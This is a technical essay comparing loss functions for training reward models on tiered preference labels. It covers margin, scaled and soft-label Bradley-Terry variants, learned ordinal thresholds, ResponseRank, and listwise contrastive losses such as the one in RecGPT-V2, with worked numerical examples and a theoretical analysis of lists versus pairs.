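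The reward models chose better answers than the rubrics that produced their labels. When choosing among answers from five language models, the content model selected answers that averaged 66.3 on a legal benchmark, against 60.3 for the rubric. The reasoning model reached 50.5 on another benchmark, against 47.8. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to breaking ties, since rubrics often give the same score to answers of different quality. But a pointwise model trained on the same scores would also produce a continuous output that breaks ties, and they didn't train one, so their result supports learning a reward model from rubric scores but doesn't support using pairs in particular.

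### Three ways to add the size of the gap

According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to a chosen and a rejected answer. Several developers instead include the strength of the preference in the loss. Their methods were designed for graded comparisons, so applying them to tiers requires assuming that a two-tier gap is a stronger preference than a one-tier gap.

Meta's Llama 2 used a margin $m$ inside the logistic function:

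$$L = -\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues report that Meta tried margins from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 2, a pair in which the better answer scores 2 points higher has the same loss as a pair with equal scores and no margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the improvements diminished with scale.

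Scaled Bradley-Terry, from HelpSteer2-Preference, puts the number outside the logarithm:

$$L = -m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data. HelpSteer2-Preference used weights of 3, 2 and 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* used steeper weights, from 10 down to 1, in its tier-weighted baseline. It adapted them from INF-ORM, an earlier reward model for which GPT-4o judged how much better the chosen answer was.

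Apple's researchers used soft labels, which replace the certainty that $y_c$ is better with a probability $p$:

$$L = -p\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_r-r_c)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_c-r_r)=p$, so the target difference is 2.94 for a $p$ of 0.95 and 0.62 for a $p$ of 0.65. Losses with margins or weights have no such target. They keep pushing the scores apart, though more weakly as the difference grows.

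The table shows the force that each loss applies to a pair whose scores already differ by 2. The margin is 1 for a one-tier gap and 2 for a two-tier gap. The weights are also 1 and 2, and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.95.

| Loss | S against A | S against B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Margin | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| Scaled | 0.119 | 0.238 |
| Soft label | −0.131 | 0.069 |

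The negative number means that the soft-label loss pulls the scores closer together, because they are already further apart than they should be for a probability of 0.75.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods rely on arbitrary numbers, which developers must choose again whenever the levels change, and that none comes from a model of how people grade their preferences. Under the margin loss, for example, if two answers have equal scores and the margin is 2, each gets a 12% chance of beating the other, and the two chances don't add up to 1. The objection is weaker for soft labels, because $p$ can stand for the share of annotators who would agree with the preference.

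### Learned thresholds on the difference

Afsharrad and colleagues' alternative applies ordinal regression to the score difference $d = r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Thresholds divide the possible differences into intervals, one for each level of preference, and training learns the thresholds together with the scores. For a level whose interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, the probability is

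$$P(\text{level}\mid d)=\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}}-d)$$

With three tiers, the difference between two answers' tiers ranges from −2 to +2, which gives five levels separated by four thresholds. The middle level covers answers of about equal quality, so a developer willing to treat same-tier answers as equal could use all fifteen pairs.

Suppose the thresholds are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and $s_1$ scores 2 points higher than $a_1$. The model's probability for a one-tier gap is $\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)\approx 0.462$, so the negative log-likelihood loss is $-\ln(0.462)\approx 0.772$. If the second answer had been in tier B, the correct level would have had a probability of 0.269, and the loss would have been 1.313.

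Their other loss, the all-threshold loss, treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question, as WildReward does for single answers:

$$L=\sum_{\zeta\text{ below the correct interval}}-\log\sigma(d-\zeta)\;+\sum_{\zeta\text{ above it}}-\log\sigma(\zeta-d)$$

For the same two cases, the loss gives 0.682 and 1.682. It adds a penalty for each threshold that the prediction is on the wrong side of, so a prediction that is several levels off gets several penalties.

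Both losses can fall without the model ordering the answers any better. If training doubles every score and every threshold in the example, the difference becomes 4 and the correct interval runs from 2 to 6. The first loss falls from 0.772 to 0.272, although the order of the answers is unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair is in its correct interval, scaling up the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best solution. They therefore add a penalty $\lambda\sum\zeta^2$ on large thresholds, which also limits the scores. In a run without the penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. Plain Bradley-Terry has a similar problem, because once every pair is ordered correctly, moving the scores further apart always lowers its loss.

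Afsharrad and colleagues compared their losses with the three hand-set methods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which both have seven levels of preference. They tested a symmetric form of the likelihood loss, in which the thresholds for "worse" mirror those for "better", and an asymmetric form, in which training sets each threshold separately. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the six combinations of model and dataset, and the number of times it came first across both benchmarks.

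| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | First places out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Likelihood, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric likelihood loss scores 1.7 points higher than the best hand-set method on RewardBench and 1.0 higher on RM-Bench. The other two learned-threshold losses do no better than the margin, so learning the thresholds doesn't guarantee an improvement. Each result comes from a single random seed, and another experiment in the paper suggests that chance can move the scores by more than these leads. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted 75% of the training labels one level up or down, the Llama model's RewardBench average fell from 84.3 to 80.8, but it was 84.6 when they shifted all of the labels.

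Plain Bradley-Terry is missing from the benchmark tables but appears in a separate analysis. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, it misordered 433 RewardBench pairs, while the symmetric likelihood loss misordered 282. The average error, measured as the gap between the two scores, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Smaller errors would help in reinforcement learning, where a confident mistake in the reward can make the policy worse. However, the penalty on thresholds shrinks the whole reward scale, so some of the reduction may only reflect smaller scores. Dividing each error by the model's typical score gap would have corrected for this.

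The learned thresholds also helped the model predict how strong a preference was. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead fitted thresholds to already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. Developers have more reason to learn the thresholds during training if they want score gaps that match people's stated preferences than if they only want a better ranking.

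### Ranking the comparisons themselves

ResponseRank uses only the order of preference strengths, so it needs neither hand-set numbers nor thresholds. Kaufmann and colleagues start with a signal that may indicate strength, such as how quickly an annotator decided. They group comparisons whose signals should be comparable, for example those by one annotator, and sort each group from strongest to weakest. They train the reward model so that stronger preferences get larger score differences.

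The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The ranked items here are whole comparisons, which can come from different prompts, and each comparison's value is its score difference. An artificial item with a fixed value of 0 comes last, to keep the differences positive. For two comparisons with differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, the first being the stronger preference, the probability of the correct ranking is

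$$P=\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

If $d_1$ is 2 and $d_2$ is 1, the loss is 0.72. If the two values are swapped, the loss is 1.53, while the sum of two Bradley-Terry losses is 0.44 in both cases. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes $e^{d}/(e^{d}+1)=\sigma(d)$, which is plain Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

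Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotations each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one randomly chosen annotation per comparison and repeated every experiment with 30 seeds.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 | 80.0 |
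| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |

Using agreement among annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Using the annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.414$). Response time did no better than a random order on RewardBench 2, perhaps because the measured time also included writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

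With annotator agreement as its signal, ResponseRank matched the baseline's final RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer comparisons, but it had information that the baseline didn't. Measuring agreement takes four annotations, so each comparison cost four times as much to label. Kaufmann and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a control that gave Bradley-Terry the same agreement scores as soft labels. Bradley-Terry gained only 0.5 points, which was not significant, so the ranking loss made better use of the extra annotations than soft labels did.

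Tier gaps could also serve as a strength signal, with S against B ranked above S against A. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test this, but their stated-strength variant is the closest equivalent because it also has only a few levels. Comparisons of equal strength can't go in the same ranking, and "slight" was more common than "clear", so a third of the comparisons had no partner and used plain Bradley-Terry instead. Tiers would produce similar ties, since S against A and A against B are both one tier apart. Errors in the signal can also do harm, as when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement scores and the model did worse than one trained without any strength signal, although rankings of only two comparisons were much less affected.

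## The case for comparing whole lists

The argument for listwise losses began in research on ranking documents for search engines, long before anyone trained reward models on chatbot answers. In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) objected that training on pairs ignores the fact that a ranking model has to produce an ordered list. They proposed treating each list as one training example.

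The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* makes a similar case for reward models trained on tier labels. RecGPT-V2 is a recommendation system for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. The report argues that pointwise training "treats samples independently, losing the relative preference structure" that the policy needs. Its listwise loss contrasts each answer with every answer from a lower tier, so it "implicitly captures all pairwise relationships" between tiers. The report describes better results with this loss than with a pointwise reward model.

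This argument is stronger against pointwise losses than against pairwise ones, because the twelve pairs in the Moon example also cover every relationship between tiers. Any advantage of training on the whole list rather than on those pairs must come from how much weight the loss gives each relationship.

### From judge to reward model

RecGPT-V2 uses language models to predict what kinds of product a shopper may want and to write a short line recommending a product. For a toy, it might write "Spins like a blue butterfly in the air." No formula can measure the quality of such a line, so the developers built a judge from several evaluators, each checking one dimension of quality. For recommendation lines, the seven dimensions are relevance, factuality, clarity, safety, timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness.

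Another model, the Senior Reviewer, combines the verdicts in two steps. It first puts any output with a negative verdict on any dimension in tier B, however attractive the output is. It then sorts the remaining outputs into S or A based on their pattern of positive verdicts, using a threshold that controls how strict tier S is.

The developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, partly on human labels. To get enough irrelevant examples, they also paired outputs with the wrong users. The judge agreed with people about whether an output belonged in tier S for 82% of product predictions and 70% of recommendation lines. The tier labels for the recommendation lines therefore contain many errors, which a reward model can learn.

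The judge takes too much computation to run on every answer during reinforcement learning, and its three labels are coarse. If it puts every answer in a GRPO group in tier A, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The developers therefore trained a reward model to turn the judge's labels into a continuous score. They started from the judge's weights, which already reflected the quality standards, and swapped in a scoring layer. To stabilize training, they added a sigmoid (the logistic function $\sigma$), which keeps the score between 0 and 1 but also limits how far apart the tiers' scores can be.

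The answers in each training group share a prompt, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every answer. This saves computation, but training with a pairwise loss on the same group could save it too.

### The tiered contrastive loss

Let $r_i$ be the score of answer $i$ and $t_i$ its tier, numbered from 1 for the lowest. The loss for one prompt is

$$L = -\sum_{i\,:\,t_i>1}\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+\sum_{j\,:\,t_j<t_i}e^{r_j}}$$

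The fraction is the softmax probability that answer $i$ ranks first when compared with all the answers from lower tiers together. The outer sum has one term for each answer above the bottom tier.

The Moon question has four contests, one for each S and A answer. Each S answer competes with $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and each A answer competes with $b_1$ and $b_2$. The B answers appear only as opponents. Answers from the same tier don't compete, so the loss doesn't directly penalize any difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$. If all six answers were in one tier, every fraction would be 1 and the loss would be zero.

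Several well-known losses are special cases. With one answer in each of two tiers, the fraction is $e^{r_c}/(e^{r_c}+e^{r_r})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability.

With one answer in each of three tiers, the loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model. This model builds a ranking from the top down. It picks the best answer with softmax probabilities, removes it, picks the best of the rest in the same way, and continues until no answers are left. If the answers are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

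$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{r_i}}$$

The last factor is always 1. For three answers, the other two factors are the probability that S beats both A and B, and the probability that A beats B. The negative logarithm of this product is therefore the tiered loss.

With one answer in the upper of two tiers and many in the lower, the loss becomes InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 for learning representations of data. A model trained with InfoNCE learns to pick the one true match for a context out of a set of false ones:

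$$L=-\log\frac{e^{r_+/\tau}}{e^{r_+/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $r_+$ is the score of the true match, the $r_j$ are the scores of the false ones, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which RecGPT-V2 in effect sets to 1. *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes how search developers use this loss, with a query as the context and a relevant document as the true match. The false matches are often documents that an earlier search stage ranked highly but nobody had labelled relevant.

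InfoNCE has only two levels of relevance. Esfandiarpoor, Zerveas and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Contrastive Learning*, criticize it for treating all documents without a "relevant" label as equally bad. They had language models write documents at several levels of relevance to each query, then trained search models on these graded lists. These models did much better than ones trained with InfoNCE, but the researchers also switched to a different listwise loss, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the grades.

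### Several good answers to one prompt

When a prompt has more than one S answer, there are two ways to extend InfoNCE. The tiered loss gives every S answer its own contest. The alternative is to pool the S answers by adding their exponentials inside the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{pooled}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in S}e^{r_i}}{\sum_{i\in S}e^{r_i}+\sum_{j\notin S}e^{r_j}}$$

*Ranking Info Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Hoffmann, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) explains that separate contests require every positive example to score well, while pooling requires only some of them to. Suppose $s_1$ scores 3, $s_2$ scores 0 and a single A answer scores 1. With separate contests, the gradient pushing $s_2$ upward is 0.73. With pooling, it is about 0.005, because $s_1$ already outscores the A answer.

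Pooling therefore protects the model if $s_2$ is a bad answer with the wrong label. But if $s_2$ is an excellent answer in an unusual style, the pooled loss barely trains the model to recognize it. *SWEPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted form of pooling to train a policy. RecGPT-V2 uses separate contests, although its judge often disagrees with people about which recommendation lines are better.

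Hoffmann and colleagues tried both versions on Cifar-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. They treated images of the same class as the best match for a photograph and other images from the same group as the next best. Apart from temperatures that vary by rank, their version with separate contests has the same structure as the RecGPT-V2 loss. The nearest image was of the right class 76.7% of the time with separate contests and 77.6% with pooling. A loss with separate contests that ignored the broader groups reached 74.5%. For these image models, using the extra tier improved accuracy more than switching from separate contests to pooling.

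### The exact likelihood of a set of tiers

When tiers contain several answers, the tiered loss no longer follows exactly from the Plackett-Luce model. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) studies labels that put items in ordered groups without ordering the items inside each group. The exact probability of such a partition is the sum of the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every full ranking that agrees with it.

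Eight of the 720 possible rankings of the Moon answers agree with their tiers. If all six scores are equal, every ranking is equally likely, so the exact probability of the partition is 8/720, or 1/90. The tiered loss multiplies the probabilities of its four contests instead:

$$\frac15\times\frac15\times\frac13\times\frac13=\frac1{225}$$

The Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to adding random Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the answers by the result. The first factor of 1/5 is the chance that $s_1$ ranks above all four lower answers, and the second is the same chance for $s_2$. Multiplying them treats the two events as independent. But both S answers are compared with the same four answers, so if $s_1$ ranks above them all, those four probably received low noise. This raises the chance that $s_2$ also ranks above them to 1/3. The probability that both S answers come out ahead is therefore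 1/15, not 1/25.

Ma and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this shared luck. For a tier $T$ and the set $R$ of all answers below it,

$$P(T\succ R)=\int_0^1\prod_{i\in T}\Big(1-u^{\,e^{r_i-r_R}}\Big)\,du,\qquad r_R=\log\sum_{j\in R}e^{r_j}$$

The variable $u$ represents how well the lower answers did by chance, with values near 1 meaning unusually well. Each factor is the chance that one answer in $T$ still beats them. If $T$ contains a single answer, the integral equals the fraction in the tiered loss. If $T$ contains more, the tiered loss in effect integrates each factor separately and multiplies the results. Because all the factors fall as $u$ rises, this product is never larger than the exact probability, so the tiered loss is an upper bound on the exact loss.

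The exact and tiered losses may differ little in practice when tiers are small. With equal scores, the exact loss pushes each S answer up by 0.73, each A answer up by 0.22 and each B answer down by 0.95. The tiered loss pushes them in the same directions by 0.80, 0.27 and 1.07, so the proportions are similar and the steps slightly larger.

The exact loss is also practical to compute for a reward model. If the model sees only two or three answers per tier, it can simply sum over the two or six possible orders within the tier. This is impractical for large tiers, since twenty answers have more than $10^{18}$ orders, but the integral avoids the sum and takes compute that grows roughly with the cube of the tier's size. Most of the compute goes to running the language model on each answer, which both losses require.

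A poor approximation can make results worse, however. Ma and colleagues compared the exact loss with an older approximation that makes answers from the same tier compete, using four datasets where a model has to find the correct tags for a document. Models trained with the exact loss put a correct tag first more often on all four, by between 0.6 and 11.7 percentage points. The approximation also did worse than RankNet, the pairwise loss, on three of the four. The tiered loss doesn't make answers from the same tier compete, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it. Their documents had between 5 and 76 correct tags on average, depending on the dataset, and most of those tiers are much larger than the ones a reward model is likely to see.

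The exact loss also inherits the Plackett-Luce assumption that the odds between two answers never depend on which other answers are present, which Ma and colleagues point out is sometimes too strong. Suppose that $s_1$ and $a_1$ have equal scores, so each has a 1/2 chance of being picked as the better one. If the list gains an exact copy of $a_1$, the chance for $s_1$ falls to 1/3, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. Policies often write nearly identical answers to a prompt. In the tiered loss, the copy raises the upward push on $s_1$ from 0.50 to 0.67. The increase is larger in a sum over pairs, where the push doubles to 1.

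### Where the gradient goes

The gradient shows how a listwise loss differs. Suppose one answer from each tier has an unbounded score, with 1.0 for S, 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The softmax over all three gives S a probability of 0.449, A 0.368 and B 0.183. Once S is removed, the softmax over the remaining two gives A 0.668 and B 0.332.

The gradient of a negative log softmax probability with respect to the score of the answer that should rank first is that answer's probability minus 1. For every other answer, the gradient is its probability. The gradient on S is $0.449-1=-0.551$. A gets $+0.368$ from the comparison where S should rank first and $-0.332$ from the comparison where A should rank above B, for a total of $+0.036$. B gets $0.183+0.332=+0.515$. Training moves scores against the gradient, so S's score rises, B's falls and A's falls very slightly.

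A sum of Bradley-Terry losses over all three pairs gives the same directions with different sizes.

| | Tiered loss | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Downward push on A from S | 0.368 | 0.450 |
| Downward push on B from S | 0.183 | 0.289 |
| Downward push on B from A | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Total gradient on S | −0.551 | −0.739 |
| Total gradient on A | +0.036 | +0.118 |
| Total gradient on B | +0.515 | +0.621 |

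The tiered gradients are smaller because a single contest pushes its winner up by at most 1, however many opponents there are, while each pair can contribute as much as 1. This difference in overall size matters little, since a higher learning rate can make up for it. But the losses also divide the push differently, with S pushing A down 2.0 times as hard as it pushes B in the tiered loss and 1.6 times as hard in the pairwise loss.

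Lists and pairs differ most when the model is badly wrong, because the softmax then concentrates much more strongly on the highest-scoring rival. Suppose S scores 0, A scores 3 and B scores 0. The softmax applies a downward push of 0.91 to A and only 0.05 to B, a ratio of 20 to 1. The pairwise pushes are 0.95 and 0.50, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. If S is far ahead of both, the two losses give nearly the same ratio, because the pairwise push $1-\sigma(d)$ is then close to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the lead of S over its rival.

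Concentrating on the top rival makes sense if the reward model will select answers or train a policy, since an overrated answer is the most likely to be chosen or reinforced. It is riskier when labels are noisy, because an A answer may score highly when it is excellent and the judge rated it too low. Most of the softmax loss's gradient then goes toward fitting the wrong label.

The temperature in InfoNCE controls this effect. The ratio of the two pushes from S is $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\tau}$. For a gap of 0.7, it is about 2 at a temperature of 1 and about 1,100 at a temperature of 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues use a low temperature for the top rank and higher temperatures for lower ranks. The low temperature makes the model concentrate on telling the best matches from the next best. RecGPT-V2 has no adjustable temperature, so with scores between 0 and 1 the ratio can't exceed $e$, about 2.7.

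The number of opponents also matters. When the six Moon scores start equal, the sum over pairs pushes the S, A and B scores by +2, 0 and −2, as described earlier, so the S–A and A–B gaps grow at the same rate. Under the tiered loss, the pushes are +0.80, +0.27 and −1.07, so the A–B gap grows 2.5 times as fast as the S–A gap. This happens because each S answer's downward push is split among four lower answers, while each A answer's is split between only two, and the B answers receive both. Early in training, the tiered loss therefore does more to separate bad answers from average ones than to separate average answers from superior ones.

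### Related losses and what they train

ListNet, the method of Cao and colleagues, converts both the labels and the scores into probabilities with a softmax and minimizes the cross-entropy between them:

$$L=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}},\quad p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

With tiers numbered 3, 2 and 1, the target probabilities $q_i$ for one answer per tier are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradient on each score is $p_i-q_i$, which for scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 gives −0.216, +0.123 and +0.093. ListNet pushes A down harder than B because A is much too close to S. It stops when neighbouring tiers are exactly one point apart, while the tiered loss keeps pushing unbounded scores further apart. The drawback is that with ListNet, as with squared error, someone has to decide how far apart the tiers should be.

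ListMLE, from *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008), minimizes the negative log-probability of a full ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. Tier labels don't rank responses within the same tier, so ListMLE would treat an arbitrary order of those responses as a preference.

Several newer losses use lists to train the policy itself, without a separate reward model. They replace the score $r_i$ with a number computed from the policy's probability for the answer, so lowering the loss makes better answers more likely. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the Plackett-Luce loss to the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. InfoNCA, from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), has the same form as ListNet, with numerical ratings as the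 labels. Hard Preference Sampling, from *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), contrasts only the best answer with the others.

| Loss | Opponents of each answer | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered contrastive loss | All answers from lower tiers | Reward model |
| ListNet | All other answers, including peers | Search ranker |
| ListMLE | All answers ranked below it | Search ranker |
| Ranked InfoNCE (Hoffmann and colleagues) | All examples of lower rank | Image and video models |
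| Preference Ranking Optimization | All answers ranked below it | Policy |
| InfoNCA | All other answers, including peers | Policy |
| Hard Preference Sampling | For the best answer only, one sampled from the rest | Policy |

*Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) uses a pairwise loss despite its title, so it doesn't belong in this table. The loss sums Bradley-Terry terms that compare the best answer with each rejected one, so it doesn't concentrate on the highest-scoring rejected answer as a softmax does.

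Results from policy training are only indirect evidence about reward models, and they are mixed. Song, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and scored its answers with a separate reward model. With two answers per prompt, their ranking method scored 55.4 and DPO scored 52.8. But a ranking of two answers is just a pair, so this lead must come from other parts of the method, such as its extra training on the best answer. Adding a third answer from Alpaca put DPO ahead, 59.3 to 58.7, while adding one from ChatGPT instead put the ranking method ahead, 68.0 to 64.1.

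The two methods also differ in which weaker answers they emphasize. Song, Yu and colleagues propose heavier penalties for answers that are much worse than the preferred one. Zou and colleagues argue that a model learns more from "hard" answers, which are nearly as good as the best. Their method samples one weaker answer at a time, favoring the worst answers at the start of training and gradually shifting toward the hard ones. Training with this method took 64 hours, compared with 168 for the full Plackett-Luce loss and 63 for Bradley-Terry.

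Zou and colleagues also object to ranking the weaker answers against each other. If one harmful answer is slightly less harmful than another, the Plackett-Luce loss trains the policy to prefer the less harmful one. In their small user study, 20 people rated answers to 30 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. A policy trained with Hard Preference Sampling averaged 3.93, one trained on single pairs 3.82, and one trained on full rankings 3.69.

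This objection is weaker for a reward model. A policy needs to produce only good answers, but a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes. Early in training, a group may contain nothing above tier A, and a reward model that had not been trained to distinguish A from B couldn't guide the policy toward better outputs. In RecGPT-V2, tier A is also reserved for outputs that meet the minimum standard on every dimension, so when the judge's labels are right, ranking A above B never means preferring one defective output to another.

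## Does a ranked list carry more information than its pairs?

A ranked list holds the same information as the full set of its pairs. Advocates of listwise losses often argue that a list holds a richer signal than comparisons do. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts full rankings with "isolated pairwise comparisons". The argument is correct if the alternative is one pair per prompt.

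### Counting the outcomes

If a judge has to put two of the six Moon answers in each of three tiers, there are $6!/(2!\,2!\,2!) = 90$ possible results. Learning which one is correct provides $\log_2 90 \approx 6.5$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A full ranking has 720 possible results and provides 9.5 bits. The extra 3 bits give the order of the two answers within each tier, one bit per tier.

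The twelve cross-tier pairs carry all 6.5 bits, because the number of comparisons an answer wins determines its tier. A single pair, such as $s_1$ beating $b_1$, leaves 36 of the 90 partitions possible, so it carries only 1.3 bits. A recipe that keeps one pair per prompt therefore discards about four fifths of the information.

A judge who can use each tier any number of times has $3^6 = 729$ ways to label the six answers. Partitions and pairs can each distinguish only 603 cases. For example, neither shows whether six equal answers are all superior or all bad, a difference that only a pointwise loss uses.

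The annotator's task matters more than how a developer stores the result. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared ranking all the options with picking only the best, using a driving simulator and a lunar lander game. Learning was faster with full rankings, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. This is consistent with the number of possible answers, which is six for ranking three options and five for picking the best of five. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a similar result for a learner searching for the best item. Naming the winner of a larger group takes as many rounds as comparing pairs, but ranking the top $m$ items cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about $m$.

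Building a ranked list can also reduce the number of comparisons needed to collect pairs. *Listwise Reward Estimation*, a method from robotics, inserts each new attempt at a task into an existing ranking by binary search, which takes about two comparisons. The finished list implies many more pairs than anyone judged directly, and the method trains its reward model on them with a pairwise loss.

### Two ways to fit the same rankings

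In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed which of two losses makes better use of the same rankings. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the prompt and answer, so training only estimates the weights. They also assumed that people rank $K$ answers exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes. The first loss is minimized by maximizing the Plackett-Luce probability of the full rankings. The second splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

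Fitting the full ranking likelihood and splitting each ranking into pairs both converge on the true weights. Splitting works because, in a Plackett-Luce ranking, the chance that one answer ranks above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever else is on the list. Its only error is treating pairs from the same ranking as independent. With many rankings, the full likelihood is more precise, because no well-behaved estimator has a lower large-sample variance than maximum likelihood when the model is correct. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full likelihood had the smaller error, and that the difference was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

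The advantage can be modest, as a simple case shows. Suppose that people repeatedly rank the same $K$ answers, which are in fact equally good, and that each answer has its own score to estimate. Relative to the full likelihood, the number of rankings needed for the same precision is

$$\frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}\ \text{ with all pairs,}\qquad 2(K-H_K)\ \text{ with one random pair per ranking,}$$

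where $H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$.

| Answers per ranking | Full likelihood | All pairs | One random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.06 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.10 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.14 | 12.3 |

The figures would differ for answers of unequal quality, but in this case a developer gains far more by going from one pair to all six pairs of a four-answer ranking than by then replacing the pairwise loss with a listwise one.

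Zhu and colleagues couldn't prove that longer rankings help. Their error bound for the full likelihood actually grows with $K$, which they attribute to a loose analysis. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the benefit for a learner that chooses what people rank. They kept the assumptions of a linear reward and Plackett-Luce rankings. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner receives a prompt and picks up to $K$ answers whose ranking should reduce its uncertainty most. It ends with a policy that chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward. If every list has $K$ answers and the reward has $d$ features, the policy's average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most on the order of

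$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

plus a term that fades faster as $T$ grows. Making the lists four times as long therefore halves the main part of the bound. This part is the same whether the learner uses the Plackett-Luce loss or splits each ranking into pairs. The fading term grows with $K^4$ for the Plackett-Luce loss but doesn't grow with $K$ for pairs, so the guarantee for pairs is better in short runs.

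Pairs also did better in Lee and colleagues' experiments. In a simulation with 100 prompts, 100 possible answers and lists of five, the shortfall after 200 rounds was about 0.04 with the Plackett-Luce loss and 0.02 with pairs. They attribute the difference to how the learner picks answers. The Plackett-Luce version estimates how useful a list would be by averaging over possible rankings, and it can only approximate that average, whereas the pairwise version calculates its estimate exactly. This advantage may not carry over to a developer with a finished set of tier labels, who doesn't choose which answers to label.

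### When people don't follow the model

These proofs assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that Plackett-Luce has the same form as the Cox model, which medical statisticians use to study survival times. Applied to preferences, the Cox model's central assumption allows people to value an answer differently, but requires the distributions of value for any two answers to keep a fixed relationship along the whole scale. An answer that some people love and others hate can break this assumption, and Nagpal warns that both Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry will then probably misestimate preferences.

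The full likelihood can do worse than pairs in this situation. Suppose half the raters rank answer $x$ first, the other half rank it last, and everyone orders $y$ and $z$ at random. Each of the three pairs splits evenly, so Bradley-Terry correctly gives all three answers the same score. The best-fitting Plackett-Luce model gives $x$ a score about 0.25 below the others and predicts that it will win only 44% of its comparisons. This happens because an answer ranked first wins one round of the step-by-step choice, while an answer ranked last loses two.

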